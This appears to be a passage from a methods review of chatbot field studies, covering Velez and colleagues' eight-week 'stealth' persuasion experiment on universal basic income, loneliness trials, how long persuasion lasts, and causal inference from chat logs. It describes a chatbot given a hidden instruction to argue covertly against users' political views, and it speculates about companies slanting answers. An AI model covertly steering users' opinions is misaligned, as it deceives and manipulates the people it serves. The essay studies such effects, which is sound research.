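Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during something close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

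- **Control (1,106 people)** used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks.
- **Stealth (1,422 people)** used the same chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- **Single-shot (632 people)** used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation, inside the final survey, with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view of UBI.

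In the final survey, the first two groups chatted about autumn instead. Everyone answered three questions about UBI just before this last chat and again just after it. The answers before the chat measure the stealth effect, and those after it measure the overt effect. Before the chat, the single-shot group had used only the unmodified chatbot, so it could count as a second control group for the stealth effect. Participants also answered one of the three questions in weekly surveys, which showed no detectable stealth effect in any week.

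Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, and one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The effects on support for a monthly payment of $1,500 were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The stealth effect was significant in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered (p = 0.025), but its 95% interval just touches zero.

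UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, the chatbot had not yet mentioned it to two-thirds of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60% of the group. A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can therefore reach a large share of users if they use the chatbot often enough. These users averaged about 65 conversations each, partly because the researchers paid them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten.

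Figures from commercial chatbots require similar caution. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The share of users who discuss an election at some point in a campaign could be much higher, or only slightly higher if the same few people keep returning to the subject.

### Stealth and overt persuasion differ in more than openness

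The overt effect was about ten times the stealth effect, but the two treatments differed in more than secrecy. Many people in the stealth group never received the treatment. Assignment to that group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the model argued for the assigned side. If the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07. In some other conversations, the model mentioned UBI but hedged. If those also moved people towards the assigned side, 0.07 is too high.

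Timing differed too. The single-shot group answered immediately after their conversation, whereas people in the stealth group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents who had written something that gave the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey:

| Stealth effect among | Standard deviations | Overt effect divided by this |
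|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 | about 11 |
| People the argument reached | 0.068 | about 5 |
| People it reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | about 2.6 |

Recency may explain the larger effect in the last row, but the researchers did not randomize who had a recent opening. People who had talked about money or work the day before may do so often, so they may have heard the argument more times, which could also explain the larger effect. Comparing stealth and control users within this subgroup may still be fair, because assignment hardly changed how many openings people created.

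The overt effect would also have looked smaller after a delay. In the 19-model experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14, or four times the stealth effect instead of ten times. A second survey four weeks later would have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

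Dose and attention are harder to separate. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt chat. The real gap is probably larger, since a chatbot can argue for UBI at length without repeating its name. Users in the stealth group were also trying to get something else done, and could skip a remark about UBI and still follow the conversation.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hiding the aim doesn't by itself make persuasion weak. For about a week in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A random half got a version that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other half got a balanced version. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect on UBI. The topic was different, and Velez and colleagues had not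 preregistered this test. Still, the result fits the idea that people need to be discussing the subject to be persuaded, whether or not they know the chatbot's aim.

A factorial experiment could settle the matter by varying whether the chatbot admits its aim and whether it makes a passing remark or holds a full conversation. Researchers would measure all four groups on the same day and again a month later.

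Velez and colleagues also report that the effect was no larger among people with more exposure. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to persuade them, then compared the top third, who had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, with the bottom third, who had 0.78. This is weak evidence about dose. If every conversation had added the same amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than the standard error of about 0.04. The researchers also didn't randomize the number of openings, so people with many of them may have had firmer views on economic policy.

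The direction of the argument also depended on the user's starting view: the chatbot argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters. The stealth effect was larger among opponents (0.057) than supporters (0.022), while the overt chatbot's effect was larger among supporters (0.42) than opponents (0.22). Only the 99 people who started out neutral were randomly assigned a direction, too few to show whether these differences came from the users or the arguments.

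### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. They are right about anyone who uses the effect of one paid conversation to predict the effect on a whole population. Their experiment made the comparison on one issue with participants from the same pool, and several of its features helped the chatbot. They chose an issue on which few people have settled views, paid people to keep talking, and added prompts about the economy when openings were rare.

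But the tenfold gap comes from one cautious instruction, on one issue, given to models without special training in persuasion, so it can't be used to convert experimental results to everyday use in general. A company willing to look biased could push users harder, and one that slanted its answers on many subjects would have more chances to influence them. A survey experiment remains the better guide to what happens when a user brings up the subject and wants to discuss it.

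A company whose model tries harder to persuade people may lose users. The stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than the control group to think that the platform was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to stay. Users of a commercial product could leave if they noticed the persuasion. Those who stayed would be more trusting, so the average effect among them might rise even as the total effect fell.

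### When people choose how much to use a chatbot

The main comparisons in the UBI experiment rest on random assignment. Other studies of extended use report both randomized comparisons and associations with behaviour that people chose, and readers easily confuse the two. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

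The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. Only the first finding is causal, because participants were randomly assigned to type or speak but chose for themselves how long to use the chatbot.

Lonelier people may use the chatbot more, just as curious users in an earlier example drew more claims out of the model. Heavier use would then correlate with more loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect, but average loneliness would be about the same in every assigned condition.

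Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes this bias, but not bias from changes that come later. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may use the chatbot more in the third and be lonelier in the fourth. According to *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that heavier use necessarily does harm. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. If every condition had raised loneliness by 5 points, comparing the conditions would not have revealed the increase.

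With about 330 people per mode and no adjustment for earlier scores, a randomized comparison of two modes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. A smaller effect of voice could have gone unnoticed.

Some findings combine an assigned condition with a chosen behaviour. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse wellbeing when they used it for long periods each day. Voice was assigned at random, but participants chose how long to use it. If voice attracts different people to long sessions than text does, comparing heavy users of the two reintroduces selection bias.

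To measure the effect of time spent, researchers would have to randomize it, for instance by setting a daily limit for a random half of users. A trial can also randomize companion use itself. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 21 days of using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health and relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater effects on their social lives, but this is again a difference between people, and those participants may be more inclined to report that things affect them.

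### How long the effect lasts

A conversation that changes an opinion for an afternoon matters less than one that changes it for a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the users in their study of AI and expert human persuaders. In the three experiments on policy issues, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original users, rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. These are the effects relative to the control group, for the conversations that people rated again:

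| | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's lead over humans shrank to 1.5 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

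People who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned, although that doesn't guarantee that the same kinds of people returned from each. The AI's lead also held when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the data and calculated bounds for unequal dropout. These checks support the lead of 1.5 points, but they provide less support for the remaining effect of 1.9 points, which also depends on the control group.

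The follow-up wasn't preregistered, which left the researchers free to decide when to run it and what to report. But they kept their preregistered regression and changed only the outcome, which limited their choices. They also point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researcher.

The effect in the social-media test declined similarly, from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, and was no longer detectable after nine. If the invented 10-point effect faded to 14% of its size, the 0.2-point shift in the population would become about 0.03 points. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect or add to it, but researchers can't determine which by following up on single conversations. They would need to randomize the number and spacing of conversations people have about the same issue.

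### What chat logs can show

Companies hold records of the same users over months or years, which no paid study can match. As in a crossed study, a researcher can compare Ana with herself, which removes the effect of anything about her that stays the same, such as her personality and her usual level of loneliness.

Comparing the same person at different times doesn't remove the influence of other things that change between those times. Suppose Ana uses a chatbot for 10 minutes a day in March and has a loneliness score of 40. In April her relationship ends, her use rises to 60 minutes a day and her score rises to 55. Comparing the two months gives 15 / 50 = 0.3 points of loneliness per extra daily minute, even if the chatbot had no effect.

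Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show which change came first. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) describes a study in which Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and greater use tended to precede more isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but a slowly fading friendship could also come before both the isolation and the chatbot use. The link between greater use and later isolation disappeared when they used a broader measure of social connection, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

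Logs record only what users wrote, and someone who types "good point" may not have changed their mind. Logs also make it hard to compare models, because users pick a model to suit the task. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, people could switch between DeepSeek V3.2 and the more advanced Claude Sonnet 5, and only 28% ever used the advanced option during the eight weeks. Any difference in persuasion between the two models on the platform would therefore reflect who chose each model and for what task, as well as the models themselves. In a separate experiment that assigned the models at random, one overt conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

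A company or research team can bring randomization back without taking away people's choices. One way is to randomize an encouragement and use it as an instrument, like the prompt that told a model to volunteer facts. The suggested topics in the UBI experiment went to everyone, so they can't show what extra exposure did. Suppose instead that a random half of each group had received them, with these invented results:

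| | Stealth group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who see an argument about UBI | 20% | 0% |
| Extra movement towards the assigned side (standard deviations) | 0.025 | 0.005 |

The control group shows the suggestions' own effect, which perhaps comes from getting people to think about the economy. Subtracting that effect leaves 0.02, and 0.02 / 0.20 gives an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the people who saw an argument because of the suggestions. This assumes that the suggestions' own effect is the same in both groups. Detecting a difference of 0.02 with the precision of the UBI experiment would take about 65,000 people, which is a lot for a university study but not for one run on a commercial chatbot.

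The other way is to assign the model at random inside the product and let users choose the topic and length. This measures the effect of offering a model in everyday use, including how it changes people's habits. Suppose P moves users 3 points per conversation and Q moves them 2, but people have twice as many conversations with Q. If the effects add up, Q moves them 4 points in the time that P moves them 3, and an experiment with one conversation per person would wrongly rank P above Q.

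Switching each user to the other model after a month, with the order randomized, would turn this into a crossed design and help separate persuadable users from persuasive models. The company would also have to survey a random sample of everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the product. Otherwise, if the users a model failed to persuade were the ones who left, the model would look more persuasive than it was.
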